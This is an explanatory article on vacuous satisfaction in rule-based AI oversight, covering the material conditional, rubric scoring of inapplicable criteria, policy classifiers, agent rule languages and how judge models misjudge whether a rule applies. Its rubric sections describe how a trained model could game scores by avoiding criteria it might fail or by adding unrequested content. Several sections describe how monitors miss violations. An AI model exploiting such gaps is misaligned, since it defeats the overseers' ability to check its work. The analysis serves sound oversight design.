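# Vacuous satisfaction and applicability conditions in rule-based AI oversight

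## How a rule can pass without being tested

Vacuous satisfaction occurs when a conditional rule counts as followed only because its condition was never met. The term comes from logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Vacuous satisfaction matters for AI because developers govern AI systems largely through conditional rules, such as "if a user asks for certain information, refuse" or "if a task involves spending money, ask a person first." An *overseer*, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, has to decide whether each rule applies and, if it does, whether the system obeyed it.

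Such rules reach AI systems in several ways. A *constitution* is a document that a developer writes to set out how a model should behave, and then uses in training it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and its example of a rule that could backfire is conditional: "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." A *safety classifier* is a model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that sorts prompts or answers into categories such as "asks for help with a weapon" or "harmless". Text that it doesn't put in a worrying category goes through without further checks.

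A *rubric* is a list of criteria by which a person or a model grades work. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as colleagues in an organisation, has one grading instruction that applies only when a claim is about the agent telling or asking somebody something. The grader must then judge only the words that person received. A *verifier* is a program that checks an output mechanically, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final number with a known answer. Developers use verifiers to reward models during training, and also as *gates*, checks that decide whether work can proceed.

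### The two parts of a rule

A company might write this rule for its chatbot: if a user asks about a medicine dose, the answer must advise checking with a clinician. The *applicability condition* is that a user asks about a medicine dose, and it determines when the rule applies. Engineers often call this condition the trigger, and logicians call it the antecedent. The *requirement* is what must happen when the condition holds, which here is that the answer advises checking with a clinician.

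Most rules state the condition and the requirement in one sentence. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) separates them. Each of its 240 scoring rules, six per patient case, has one field for the clinical requirement and another for the applicability conditions. This is useful because the two parts need different evidence. For the dose rule, an overseer checks the condition against the user's question and the requirement against the chatbot's answer. If it misreads the question and decides the rule doesn't apply, it has no reason to look for the advice, so it won't find out whether the chatbot met the requirement.

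### The material conditional

Classical logic treats "if A, then B" as a function of whether A is true and whether B is true, and of nothing else. Logicians call this the *material conditional*. For the dose rule it comes out like this:

| A: the user asks about a dose | B: the answer advises a clinician | If A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
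| false | false | true |

The conditional "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to "not both A and not-B" and to "either not-A, or B". If a user asks for a pancake recipe and the chatbot supplies one without mentioning clinicians, the rule holds because A and B are both false.

The Greek logician Philo of Megara proposed this definition, and Gottlob Frege built it into modern logic in 1879. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a decent argument for the bottom two lines, which can look arbitrary at first. The sentence "if it's a square, it has four sides", said of a hidden figure, is true whether the figure is a square, a rectangle that is not a square, or a triangle. Those three possibilities correspond to the three lines marked true. If the truth of a conditional depends only on the truth of its parts,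 then one true example on a line makes every conditional on that line true. Anyone who rejects this result has to deny that the truth of a conditional depends only on the truth of its parts, and many philosophers do deny it.

The same thing happens to rules about whole collections. "Every answer to a dose question advises checking with a clinician" means that for each conversation, if it contains a dose question, the answer gives that advice. One counterexample would make the statement false. A week's log with no dose questions contains no counterexample, so the statement is true of that week. For the same reason, "every answer to a dose question advises doubling the dose" is also true of that week.

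Programming languages follow the same convention as logicians. Python's `all()`, which reports whether every item in a list passes some test, returns `True` for an empty list, as do its equivalents in JavaScript, Rust and C++. A programmer who writes a compliance check in the most natural way will get this behaviour without choosing it.

### What people usually mean by "if"

In ordinary speech, a false condition does not make a conditional true. If somebody warns you, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and you leave the wire alone, most people would want to know whether the wire was live before calling the warning true. Similarly, the company with the dose rule wants to know what its chatbot would do if a user asked about a dose. A log without any such question doesn't show this, just as leaving the wire alone doesn't show whether it is live.

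The gap can be put in numbers. The probability of the material conditional is

P(not-A) + P(A) × P(B given A),

whereas the quantity people usually care about is the last factor alone, the probability of B given A. Suppose that one conversation in 200 contains a dose question and that the chatbot gives the required advice in only a fifth of those. The material conditional then holds in 0.995 + 0.005 × 0.2 = 99.6% of conversations, although the chatbot fails four dose questions out of five. If dose questions become rarer, say one in a thousand, the figure climbs to 99.92% with no change in the chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version of this with weather. If there is a 20% chance that snow would make a road impassable, the material reading of "if it snows, the road will be impassable" gets a probability of 0.6 when snow is 50% likely, and 0.8 when the forecast drops to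 25%.

One alternative is to count a conditional with a false condition as void. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* reports that the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti compared conditionals to bets. If you bet that a card will be a king if it is a club, the bet is off when the card is a heart. On this account, "if A, then B" is true when A and B are both true, false when A is true and B is false, and neither when A is false.

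This fits instructions particularly well, and rules for AI systems are closer to instructions than to descriptions. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, gives a conditional instruction three possible outcomes. "If you love me, kiss me" is satisfied if you love the speaker and kiss them, violated if you love them but do not kiss them, and *avoided* if you do not love them, whether or not you kiss them. Other logicians have called the third outcome inapplicable, bypassed or void. Writing "not applicable" on a form uses the same idea.

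Suppose a doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing", and the nurse smothers the patient in the night. Under the truth table, the nurse has carried out the order, because the patient is not alive in the morning. If we treat the order as void instead, the nurse has not carried it out. But the killing still does not breach the order, so some other rule has to prohibit it.

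Void conditionals create their own problem when they are combined. In de Finetti's scheme, a conjunction is true only if every part is true, so a rulebook of fifty rules could never be true of a conversation to which one of them did not apply, and nearly all conversations would be like that. The logician William Cooper used a different conjunction, which ignores void parts and takes its value from the rest. This seems the better choice for a rulebook, because the overall verdict then depends on the rules that applied, and is void if none did.

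The material conditional is still a correct test of whether anything broke the rule, but that is all it tests. Readers go wrong when they take the absence of a breach as evidence that the system would have met the requirement had it applied.

### Four states behind one "pass"

The truth table takes the facts as given, but an overseer has to judge what they are, so a single "pass" on the dose rule can reflect any of four states.

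| State | An example under the dose rule | Did anyone test the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applied and the answer kept it | A user asks how much ibuprofen to take; the answer gives a figure and advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor | Yes |
| The rule did not apply | A user asks for a pancake recipe | No, and there was no need |
| The rule applied but the overseer judged that it did not | A user asks "how many of the white 500s can I have before bed", and the overseer sees no question about medicine | No, and there should have been |
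| The overseer examined nothing | The log failed to load | No |

Overseers report these states in different ways, and they can merge them without being unusually careless. A prompt in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asks a model whether an AI's response violates a set of rules. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every rule. If the dose rule were in that set, the pancake conversation would get a "no", just as a dose answer with the proper advice would.

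Usually this does no harm, because most rules rightly do not apply to most cases. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and requests that broke the company's election policies made up about 0.002%. Even in an election season, a rule about election questions would therefore not apply to roughly 199 conversations out of 200. An overseer that raised an alarm every time the rule did not apply would be useless. The constitution by Askell and colleagues likewise describes the vast majority of the model's interactions as everyday tasks such as coding, writing and analysis.

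These harmless passes make the harmful ones hard to find. At a rate of 0.51%, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 1,275 on elections. If an overseer overlooked one in ten of those, about 128 wrong findings of "does not apply" would be mixed in with almost 249,000 correct ones. A reviewer who picked such findings at random would read nearly 2,000 of them, on average, for each mistake.

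A rule that never applies differs from one that rarely applies. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 clauses, each meant to describe requests that a computer system should deny. Twelve covered no requests. One of these came from a rule restricting "Registered Private Receivers" in a document system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered. Every such clause passes the soundness check, which tests only whether a clause would wrongly deny a request. The clause is harmless for any individual request, but an analyst who relied on it would believe in a restriction that did not exist.

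Misjudged conditions have more varied causes. Some come from wording, like the question about "white 500s", and programs are as prone to these as people. In the same audit, some clauses were deliberately written in everyday vocabulary, using "stock refill notifications" for a resource that the system lists as `stockRefillRequest`. This produced six clauses that matched nothing, and all six passed as sound. In other cases the condition depends on something the overseer cannot see. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who writes that, as a nurse, they will sometimes ask about medications and potential overdoses. In their view, the model cannot verify this but should normally take the user at their word unless the context makes the claim implausible or the business running the service has indicated otherwise. If the dose rule made an exception for health workers, whether it applied would depend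 on this kind of claim, and an overseer reading the transcript afterwards would be no better able to check it.

An overseer that examines nothing can produce the same empty list of violations as a week without dose questions. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate in a software release process that had two checks for false alarms. Neither ran, because a database they needed was not ready. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none, and passed. Builds kept passing this way for about two weeks.

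*Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024), a study of software that validates medical data, shows how much a separate verdict can reveal. Many of the software's rules are implications, and it returns "Not Applied" instead of "Pass" when the condition is false. The automatic testing tools in the study got every validation rule to return "Not Applied", but they got a "Pass" from only 11.2 to 31.4 of the 54.1 rules, depending on the tool (the figures are averages over repeated runs and several versions of the rules). If the software had used "Pass" for both results, each tool would have appeared to get a pass from every rule, including the average of about 23 to 43 rules that never gave it a real one.

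### Vacuous passes and coverage gaps

A *vacuous pass* is a report that a system satisfied a rule when nobody tested the rule's requirement. The term covers the pancake recipe, the misread question about white tablets and the log that failed to load, so it does not by itself imply that anything went wrong. (Formal verification, the mathematical proof of a system's properties, has a related but more technical notion called vacuity.)

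A *coverage gap* is a set of situations in which unwanted behaviour would pass every rule in force. Suppose a user asks the chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it wrongly replies that they are. The question mentions no dose, so the overseer correctly finds that the dose rule does not apply. If the company has no rule about drug interactions, the dangerous answer passes every rule. A more accurate overseer would not change this, so somebody has to notice that a rule is missing and write it.

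When the possible situations form a finite list, a program can search for any that no rule covers. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) did this for eight rules that assign verdicts to AI responses, and found that none of them applied in 476 of 5,120 possible situations, about 9%. The scheme classes 384 of these as out of scope. The labelling program abstains in all 476, which leaves a visible blank. A program that looked only for violations would instead have passed any response in these situations, leaving a coverage gap wherever a bad response was possible.

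## What oversight systems do when a rule does not apply

Anyone who builds a conditional rule into an oversight system has to choose who decides whether the rule applies and what happens when it does not. In some designs, a person decides before the AI system produces any output. In others, a model decides afterwards, in the same step as it judges compliance, and does not record that decision separately.

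### Training on a constitution

The original method of training on a constitution did not check whether a principle applied to a request. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model answered a provocative request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised its answer using a principle and rewrote it. The procedure picked the principle at random at each revision step.

Suppose a constitution had 16 principles, only one of which applied to the wifi request, and the procedure made four independent random draws. It would pick the relevant principle at least once with probability 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. In the other 77% of cases, every critique would be based on a principle irrelevant to the request. Broad principles, such as one against harmful content in general, make irrelevant draws less common because they apply to most requests. An irrelevant draw only wasted a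 revision; it did not count as a pass, because the procedure produced a rewritten answer rather than a verdict. Over many thousands of requests, each principle would still be drawn for plenty of the cases it was written for, so random draws are more defensible in training than in an audit.

Developers have continued to train models on sets of principles. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a recent example, Apertus, a model that its developers at the Swiss AI Initiative aligned using principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. Askell and colleagues favour judgement in their constitution, which leaves the model to decide, while it writes an answer, which of many considerations apply to the conversation. That decision produces no verdict, and an overseer who reads only the answer may be unable to tell whether the model weighed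 a consideration and set it aside or never thought of it.

### Sorting the request first

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a method that first classifies a request by the type of response it calls for: a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. The paper gives "How can I kill myself?" as an example that calls for a soft refusal. The reward then depends on *propositions*, short statements about an answer that a grader can mark true or false. The response type determines how each proposition counts. Saying that the model can't comply is required in a hard refusal but only desirable in a soft one. Threatening language is unacceptable in both kinds of refusal, and the scheme has no entry for it when the model should comply.

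This spares the grader many irrelevant questions, but every later step depends on correct sorting. If the sorter files a request for bomb-making instructions under "comply", the reward no longer includes the requirement to refuse, and an answer with full instructions can score well on the remaining criteria. Unlike a vacuous pass in a compliance report, which leaves the model unchanged, this error changes the model through training, because the reward encourages the answer that the policy was supposed to prevent.

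### Classifiers that read a written policy

Many safety classifiers learn a fixed list of harms during training. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that this works poorly for companies, which have their own policies and revise them. Their classifier, AdaGuard, reads the policies along with each message. Given a message and six policies, it returns six verdicts, each of which must be either "Compliance" or "Violation".

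As with the dose rule, the verdict can be the same whether a policy is irrelevant or obeyed. A pancake recipe complies with a policy on hacking, and so does a question about hacking that falls under the policy's exception for security professionals.

The training data has the same feature. The developers matched each message with some policies written for its own category of harm and some written for other categories. To balance the mix, they provisionally counted the first kind as violated and the second as obeyed, and a model wrote the actual verdicts later. In the finished training and test sets, the average message violated between 16% and 19% of its policies, so a classifier that always answered "Compliance" would be right more than four times out of five. Kazemi Rad and colleagues guard against this by averaging the reward for correct verdicts separately over the two classes, which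 gives violations and compliance equal weight whenever a message has both. That seems a sensible fix for the imbalance, but irrelevant and obeyed policies still share one label.

AdaGuard can also write out its reasoning about what a policy covers and how the message relates to it. A reviewer could often tell from this reasoning whether AdaGuard judged the policy applicable. In its adaptive mode, however, AdaGuard writes this reasoning only for policies it predicts will be difficult and gives only a verdict for the rest. A policy that wrongly looks irrelevant will probably look easy too, and the reviewer would then lack the reasoning that could reveal the mistake.

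### Rule languages for agents

An AI agent can spend money or delete files, so its overseer often has to step in before an action happens. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language designed for this purpose. Each rule has three separate parts. The *trigger* is an event, such as an attempted bank transfer, the *check* is a list of conditions that must all be true, and the *enforcement* is what the system does if they are. In the paper's first example, when the agent attempts a transfer and the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user for confirmation.

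The trigger and the check together form the applicability condition. If the event occurs and every condition in the check is true, the software intervenes by stopping the agent, carrying out a preset action, asking the user, or having the model re-examine its plan. If any condition is false, the rule does nothing, and the action goes ahead unless another rule catches it. Because the software starts enforcement itself, the agent has little opportunity to ignore a rule that has fired. Most of the risk therefore lies in rules that should fire and don't. For example, if the family check recognises the user's son only by the name "Bob", the software will let a payment to a different Bob go through without asking the user.

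A rule that never fires may still be working properly. Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 25 kinds of risky code, with 30 instructions for each kind. The rules never fired for two kinds, code that lacks a default case and code with duplicate keys, though the agent ran programs 28 and 30 times, respectively. Wang and colleagues read these programs and found that the agent had not produced the bugs the instructions called for, so the rules had nothing to catch.

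The developers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules. For the coding agent, they gave the model a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. The developers attribute some of the misses to overfitting, in which the model wrote checks for the particular configuration files in its examples but not for similar ones.

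Rules for a household robot had related problems. One was meant to stop the robot from misplacing a lit candle, but didn't check whether the robot was picking up a lit candle. Another was meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, but didn't cover a kettle full of wine. For a self-driving car, the model wrote a rule that limited the speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane. The applicability conditions of all these rules were too narrow. The model also wrote a rule that was too broad. When told to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant. In two traffic-light scenarios, the requirement was at fault because the rule didn't specify what the car should do.

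The robot rules missed either about 4% or about 29% of risky cases, depending on which of the developers' descriptions is right. The developers give 95.56% both as the rules' precision (the share of interventions that were justified) and as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened. But they also report a recall of 70.96%, and recall normally means the share of risky cases caught.

*AgentRx* (2026), which diagnoses failed agent runs from their records, divides each constraint into a guard and an assertion. The guard is 1 if the constraint applies and 0 if it does not, and the assertion gives a verdict of satisfied or violated. If a log keeps both values, a reader can tell whether no violation was reported because the agent obeyed the constraint or because the guard was 0.

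Separating the parts does not help if the evidence for the condition is missing. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that screens the software tools that agents use. One of its illustrative rules denies any tool that can both run system commands and access the network, but the rule takes effect only if both facts are on record. The facts come from the tool's description, traces of its system calls, trial runs and, at the most thorough level, its source code. A malicious tool that contacts the network only under unusual circumstances may never do so in a trial run, and then the second fact is absent and the rule does not take effect. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that behaviour they can't observe may escape detection. In their test of 16 tools, half of them malicious, the logical rules nevertheless did best without source analysis, which revealed more risky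 behaviour but also led the system to block more harmless tools.

### Choosing which policies to consult

A large organisation may have too many policies to check every action against each one. Nguy (2026), in *Which Rules Matter Now?*, proposes first selecting the policies worth reading, and leaving the judgement about compliance to whoever has the authority to make it.

The method, *policy-centroid routing*, measures similarity of meaning. An encoder turns each sentence of a policy into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for what the sentence is about. The system scales these vectors to length one, averages them, and scales the average to length one again. The result is the policy's *centroid*, c. The system turns the proposed action into a vector a in the same way and computes the score

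s = a · c,

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Every policy whose score reaches a threshold fixed in advance goes to review.

In Nguy's example, an employee wants to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to a new AI vendor. In a hypothetical run, the policies on procurement, privacy, information security and AI governance reach the threshold. The cross-border transfer policy comes close, because the employee has not said where the vendor will process the data. The record-keeping policy falls short, because the request doesn't mention temporary copies, although the vendor will presumably make some.

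Averaging can also hide a narrow rule inside a long policy. Suppose nine of a policy's ten sentences point in one direction, and the tenth, on temporary copies, is at right angles to them. Their average is (0.9, 0.1), or roughly (0.99, 0.11) after scaling to unit length. An action that concerns only temporary copies then scores 0.11, even though it matches the tenth sentence perfectly, and a threshold of 0.2 would exclude the policy.

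If no policy reaches the threshold, the system abstains and the organisation must use a fallback it declared beforehand. Nguy states that an empty result never means permission. Abstaining is safer than letting the action go ahead, but it only protects against missing every relevant policy. In the transcript example, four policies go to review, so the result isn't empty and nothing signals that the records policy is absent. The method is still a proposal. The paper sets out six claims and seven studies to test them, and its worked example is synthetic.

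### The arithmetic of a partly applicable rubric

Each of these designs produces a decision about a single rule. Rubrics combine many decisions into one score, so their designers also need to choose how to count a criterion that does not apply.

Take a rubric of ten criteria for a health chatbot. A user writes in Spanish about a headache, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen and gives a dose. Six of the criteria concern children, pregnancy and other matters that don't arise. The remaining four apply:

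- If the user writes in Spanish, the answer must be in Spanish.
- If the user describes a symptom, the answer must say when to seek urgent help.
- If the answer recommends a medicine, it must say who should avoid it.
- If the answer gives a dose, it must advise checking with a clinician.

The answer meets the first three criteria and fails the fourth. Suppose the chatbot instead recommends rest and water, and leaves out the medicine and the dose. The last two criteria no longer apply, and the answer still meets the first two.

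| Treatment of inapplicable criteria | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | (6 + 3) / 10 = 0.90 | (8 + 2) / 10 = 1.00 |
| Drop them | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | 2 / 2 = 1.00 |
| Count them as failures | 3 / 10 = 0.30 | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |

Under the first two treatments, the second answer gets full marks. It may be good, or it may be useless to somebody who needed a painkiller. The score can't distinguish these cases because no criterion requires the answer to recommend anything.

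Let n be the number of criteria, a the number that apply, and m the number that apply and are met. The three scores are (n − a + m)/n, m/a and m/n. If only the user's message can affect which criteria apply, then a is the same for every answer to that message, and all three scores rise with m, so they rank the answers in the same order. Some training methods, including the one behind AdaGuard, compare several answers to the same input by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its spread. When a is fixed and above zero, this calculation gives the same result for all three scores.

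The choice matters when the answer can change a, as it can with the criteria on medicines and doses. Suppose the system would meet such a criterion with probability p.

If a score is the fraction of n criteria passed, and a system passes a given criterion with probability p when it applies, that criterion adds p/n to the score on average. If inapplicable criteria count as passes, it adds 1/n when it does not apply, so making it inapplicable raises the expected score by (1 − p)/n. Training on this score therefore rewards the system for avoiding any criterion it might fail and does not penalize it for avoiding the others.

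If the designer drops inapplicable criteria, avoidance raises the expected score when p is lower than the share of the other applicable criteria that the answer meets. The system then has a reason to avoid whatever it is worst at. In the example, avoiding only the dose criterion would raise the score from 3/4 to 3/3, while avoiding only the medicine criterion would lower it to 2/3.

If inapplicable criteria count as failures, avoiding a criterion lowers the score by p/n on average, so it never helps. But the system can now raise its score by making criteria apply. The chatbot could add an unrequested paragraph about ibuprofen in pregnancy, meet the pregnancy criterion, and raise its score from 0.30 to 0.40. This method also gives good answers low scores whenever most of the rubric is irrelevant, so scores on different requests are hard to compare.

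These are only incentives, and whether trained models learn to act on them is a separate question.

### What published rubrics do

Rubrics published in 2025 and 2026 use all three treatments. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), which tests how well AI agents answer professionals' questions about spreadsheets, explicitly counts an untriggered criterion as a pass. Of its 791 criteria, 124 are conditional. One requires a response that includes any correctly identified tenancy to state the property details for each one it includes, so a response that names no tenancies passes. Another 140 criteria are prohibitions, such as not giving amounts in pounds instead of dollars, and one criterion requires nothing. An empty response meets all of these except two prohibitions that also require an action, so it passes 263 of the 791 criteria, or 33%.

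The benchmark limits this problem in two ways. Many of its rubrics include criteria that require every member of a set, so a response that omits a tenancy to avoid describing it fails one of those criteria. The benchmark also ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and Garre and colleagues made sure that an empty response can't meet every criterion on any task. Under this all-or-nothing rule, counting inapplicable criteria as passes gives the same result as dropping them, provided that at least one criterion applies. If somebody used the fraction of criteria met as a training reward, an empty response would get about a third of the available marks, pooled across tasks.

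Training rewards often have the same property because of the answers that they permit. The judge in *RuACT* (2026) must mark each criterion as present or not present, and its instructions explain that "Apples are red" satisfies the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a response gets a 1 for each pitfall that it avoids. That is reasonable for a plain prohibition, which silence really does obey. A conditional criterion is harder, because silence leaves its requirement untested. The judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) must return true or false for every criterion, and its prompt has no instruction for a condition that never arose, so the judge has to choose. The same is true of Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, a general-purpose grader for developers, which by default asks a model for a reason, a score and a pass that is true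 or false. (If the model returns neither a pass nor a valid score, the grading fails, so at least a broken grader doesn't produce a pass.)

In AdaGuard's training, a second model grades the classifier's reasoning. One item, worth 30% of the marks for understanding the policy, is whether the reasoning handles the policy's exceptions correctly. If the policy has no exceptions, the grader must automatically award five out of five. A grader that overlooks an exception would therefore give full marks to reasoning that ignored it, even though its instructions call for one out of five if the exception matters.

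*MetaRubric* (2026) subtracts a reference value from each criterion's score so that an empty response no longer gets points for what it leaves out. The reference value is the score the criterion would get if the thing the judge looks for were absent. For "does not mention strawberries", the reference value is 1, so before weighting, a response that leaves strawberries out gets 1 − 1 = 0 and one that mentions them gets 0 − 1 = −1. The two responses still differ by one point, so the subtraction doesn't reduce the advantage of avoiding a topic over handling it badly. It mainly makes the scores easier to interpret.

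Wording can change a score in a similar way. A designer can write "warns about side effects" with a positive weight or "fails to warn about side effects" with a negative one, and an average over raw scores will treat them differently. Partly for this reason, *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for legal and financial reasoning, offers a version of its score that adjusts for the lowest score each rubric allows. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the grader classifies each item by its wording, before looking at the response, as requiring something to be present or absent. If something must be absent, the grader has to check the whole response and state what it looked for, which makes it less likely to pass the item without examining the response.

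Designers who treat applicability as a separate question usually drop rules that do not apply. *AGENTIF* (2025), which tests whether agents follow long instructions, does not check conditional constraints that were not triggered. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), the applicable criteria in each dimension share 100 points equally. One response met one of seven applicable criteria in a dimension, partly met three for half credit each, and omitted three, so it scored 100/7 × 2.5, or 35.71. If only five criteria had applied, each would have been worth 20 points instead of about 14.

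The stronger designs also fix applicability before anyone sees the output. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) grade financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, 36 of them conditional. They decide in advance which conditional criteria are relevant to each task, which leaves between 105 and 126 criteria per task. For example, the requirement that one labelled date should drive the whole model applies to any task with a time component, so an agent can't escape it by leaving dates out of its spreadsheet. *VIS-Ground* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video storytelling, likewise forbids changes to applicability after a method has produced its output.

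*VIS-Ground* also separates a check that does not apply from one that applies but has no rating yet. Suppose four checks apply, each rated from 0 to 4, and two have ratings of 4 and 3 while the other two are unresolved. The benchmark leaves the complete score blank and can report a range instead. Here the range would run from 43.75 out of 100, if both missing ratings are 0, to 93.75, if both are 4. Dropping the two unresolved checks would give 87.5 and hide the uncertainty.

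Fewer of these rubrics count inapplicable items as failures. *DynaRev* (2026) tests web agents whose goals change during a task. If a change never reaches the agent, *DynaRev* counts that change's constraints as unsatisfied. If an agent could avoid a change by finishing early, this scoring would remove the benefit of doing so.

### When nothing applies

If none of ten criteria applies, counting them as passes gives 10/10 and counting them as failures gives 0/10. Dropping them gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the designer has to choose a score for this case.

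If no criterion applies, a score of 1 would give full marks to any response that avoided the whole rubric. A score of 0 prevents this, but it also penalises a good response to a request that the rubric doesn't fit. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a toolkit for grading with language models, uses 0. Its judge can mark a criterion "cannot assess", and the user chooses whether to skip such criteria or give them some value. Skipping can have odd effects when only penalties are left, because the score then starts at 1 and falls with each fault. For example, if a rubric has one criterion that earns credit and one that imposes a penalty, a response scores 1 when the judge skips the first and finds no fault under the second, but 0 when the judge skips both.

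A third option is to report no score. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) leaves out any criterion without a valid observation, and treats the score as unavailable if no criteria remain. This most accurately describes what the grader knows, but in training the developer still has to decide what to do with the response. If the training method compares each response with its group's average, discarding one has the same direct effect as giving it an average score, which helps any response that would otherwise have scored below average.

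A simpler approach is to make sure the case can't arise. Every prompt in *PRBench* has at least one criterion with a positive weight, which keeps the denominator above zero. Every rubric in *GDP.xlsx* has at least one criterion that requires the response to state something, so an empty response fails it. For the health chatbot, an eleventh criterion requiring the answer to suggest a suitable way to relieve the headache would ensure that at least one criterion always applied. An answer that avoided the subject of medicine when the user needed some would also fail it.

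## How often models misjudge whether a rule applies

An overseer misses a violation of a conditional rule if it doesn't notice that the rule applies or doesn't notice that the system failed to meet the requirement. Models make both mistakes. They also apply rules to situations the rules don't cover, which produces false alarms.

### Where violations escape

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 responses. The dose rule applies to 500 of them, and the chatbot breaks it in 100, so its true compliance rate is 80%. In a fifth of those 500 cases, the overseer fails to see that the rule applies. It catches 90% of the violations it examines. Assume for now that it raises no false alarms.

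If the overseer overlooks violations and compliant answers equally often, it examines 400 responses, including 80 violations, and catches 72. It misses another 20 violations because it judges the rule irrelevant, and 8 because it judges the answer compliant. It reports (400 − 72)/400 = 82% compliance among the responses to which it judges the rule applies. This is close to the true rate of 80% because the overlooked cases resemble the rest. Its figure for all 10,000 responses is 99.28%, which mostly reflects how rarely users ask about doses.

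Now suppose the overseer still overlooks 100 cases, but 50 of them are violations. It examines only 50 violations and catches 45.

| | Overlooked cases resemble the rest | Overlooked cases include half the violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 72 | 45 |
| Violations missed because the rule seemed irrelevant | 20 | 50 |
| Violations missed because the answer seemed compliant | 8 | 5 |
| Reported compliance where the rule seemed to apply | 82% | 88.75% |
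| Reported compliance over all responses | 99.28% | 99.55% |
| True compliance where the rule applied | 80% | 80% |

The share of violations caught is

P(overseer sees that the rule applies, given a violation) × P(overseer flags it, given that it sees this),

which is 0.8 × 0.9 in the first column and 0.5 × 0.9 in the second. An overseer that judged answers perfectly would still catch only 80 violations in the first case and 50 in the second. A test of the second step alone, in which somebody hands the overseer only responses to which the rule applies and tells it so, would give 90% in both cases.

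The second column is fairly realistic. A chatbot that doesn't recognise "how many of the white 500s can I have before bed" as a dose question will probably leave out the advice. An overseer built on a similar model may misread the question for the same reason, and so overlook the cases the chatbot got wrong.

Even a low rate of over-application can matter when a rule rarely applies. Suppose the overseer in the first column also applies the dose rule to 2% of the other 9,500 responses. It would flag nearly all 190 of them, since responses on other topics, such as recipes, rarely advise anyone to see a clinician. The 72 real violations would make up only about 27% of its flags, and the reported compliance rate among responses where it applied the rule would fall from 82% to 56%.

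### Direct measurements

Few studies measure the first step separately, and some leave out conditional rules. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested whether model judges give the same result when they repeat an audit, and excluded every conditional instruction. The reason was that if an instruction says "if X, do Y" and Y is missing, a judge can't tell whether X was false or the system ignored the instruction. This is true when the judge can't check X, but with the dose rule, X is in the user's message, so a judge that reads the whole conversation has the information to check it.

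In the same study, the judges repeated their verdicts on unconditional instructions more than 99% of the time, but for tasks such as counting words, their stated reasons agreed in as few as 19% of runs. Consistency does not establish accuracy, since a judge that finds a rule inapplicable every time may just be repeating a mistake.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured applicability directly by comparing a judge's "not applicable" verdicts with reference labels on 100 items, for a criterion on specificity. The criterion was inapplicable to 9 items according to the labels and to 16 according to the judge, with only 6 items in common. The judge wrongly marked the criterion inapplicable in 10 of the 91 cases where it applied (11%). It also applied the criterion in 3 of the 9 cases where it shouldn't have, though nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

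The judge agreed with the labels about whether a rule applied on 87% of items, which is lower than the 91% it would have reached by never answering "not applicable".

### Matching a turn to the wrong guideline

The best evidence on how these mistakes hide violations comes from *COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They built 318 simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance. Each came with three types of guidelines: general ones that always apply, steps in a workflow, and conditional ones, such as transferring a user who asks for a human.

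To create violations with known labels, the researchers gave the agent a corrupted copy of the guidelines. They replaced 30% of the workflow steps and, half the time, one conditional guideline. The judge received the original version and had to identify which guideline governed each of the agent's turns and whether the agent had violated that guideline.

GPT-5 caught between 78% and 84% of the violations, depending on the industry. Yang and colleagues reviewed its errors by hand and found that 180 of the 256 missed violations (70.3%) came from matching the turn to the wrong guideline. Typically, the agent's faulty behaviour resembled a different step of the workflow, so GPT-5 judged it against that step and found nothing wrong. Cases where the model overlooks the applicable guideline are therefore concentrated among violations, because the violation itself makes the right guideline harder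 to recognise.

Choosing the wrong guideline also caused 119 of the 208 errors (57.2%) on compliant turns, but these errors can be harmless. In one conversation, the agent transferred a customer to a human and then said a polite goodbye. GPT-5 assigned the goodbye to the rule about transfers instead of the one about ending calls, but correctly found no violation. This counted as an error because on a compliant turn the judge must get both the guideline and the verdict right, while on a violating turn it only has to flag a violation.

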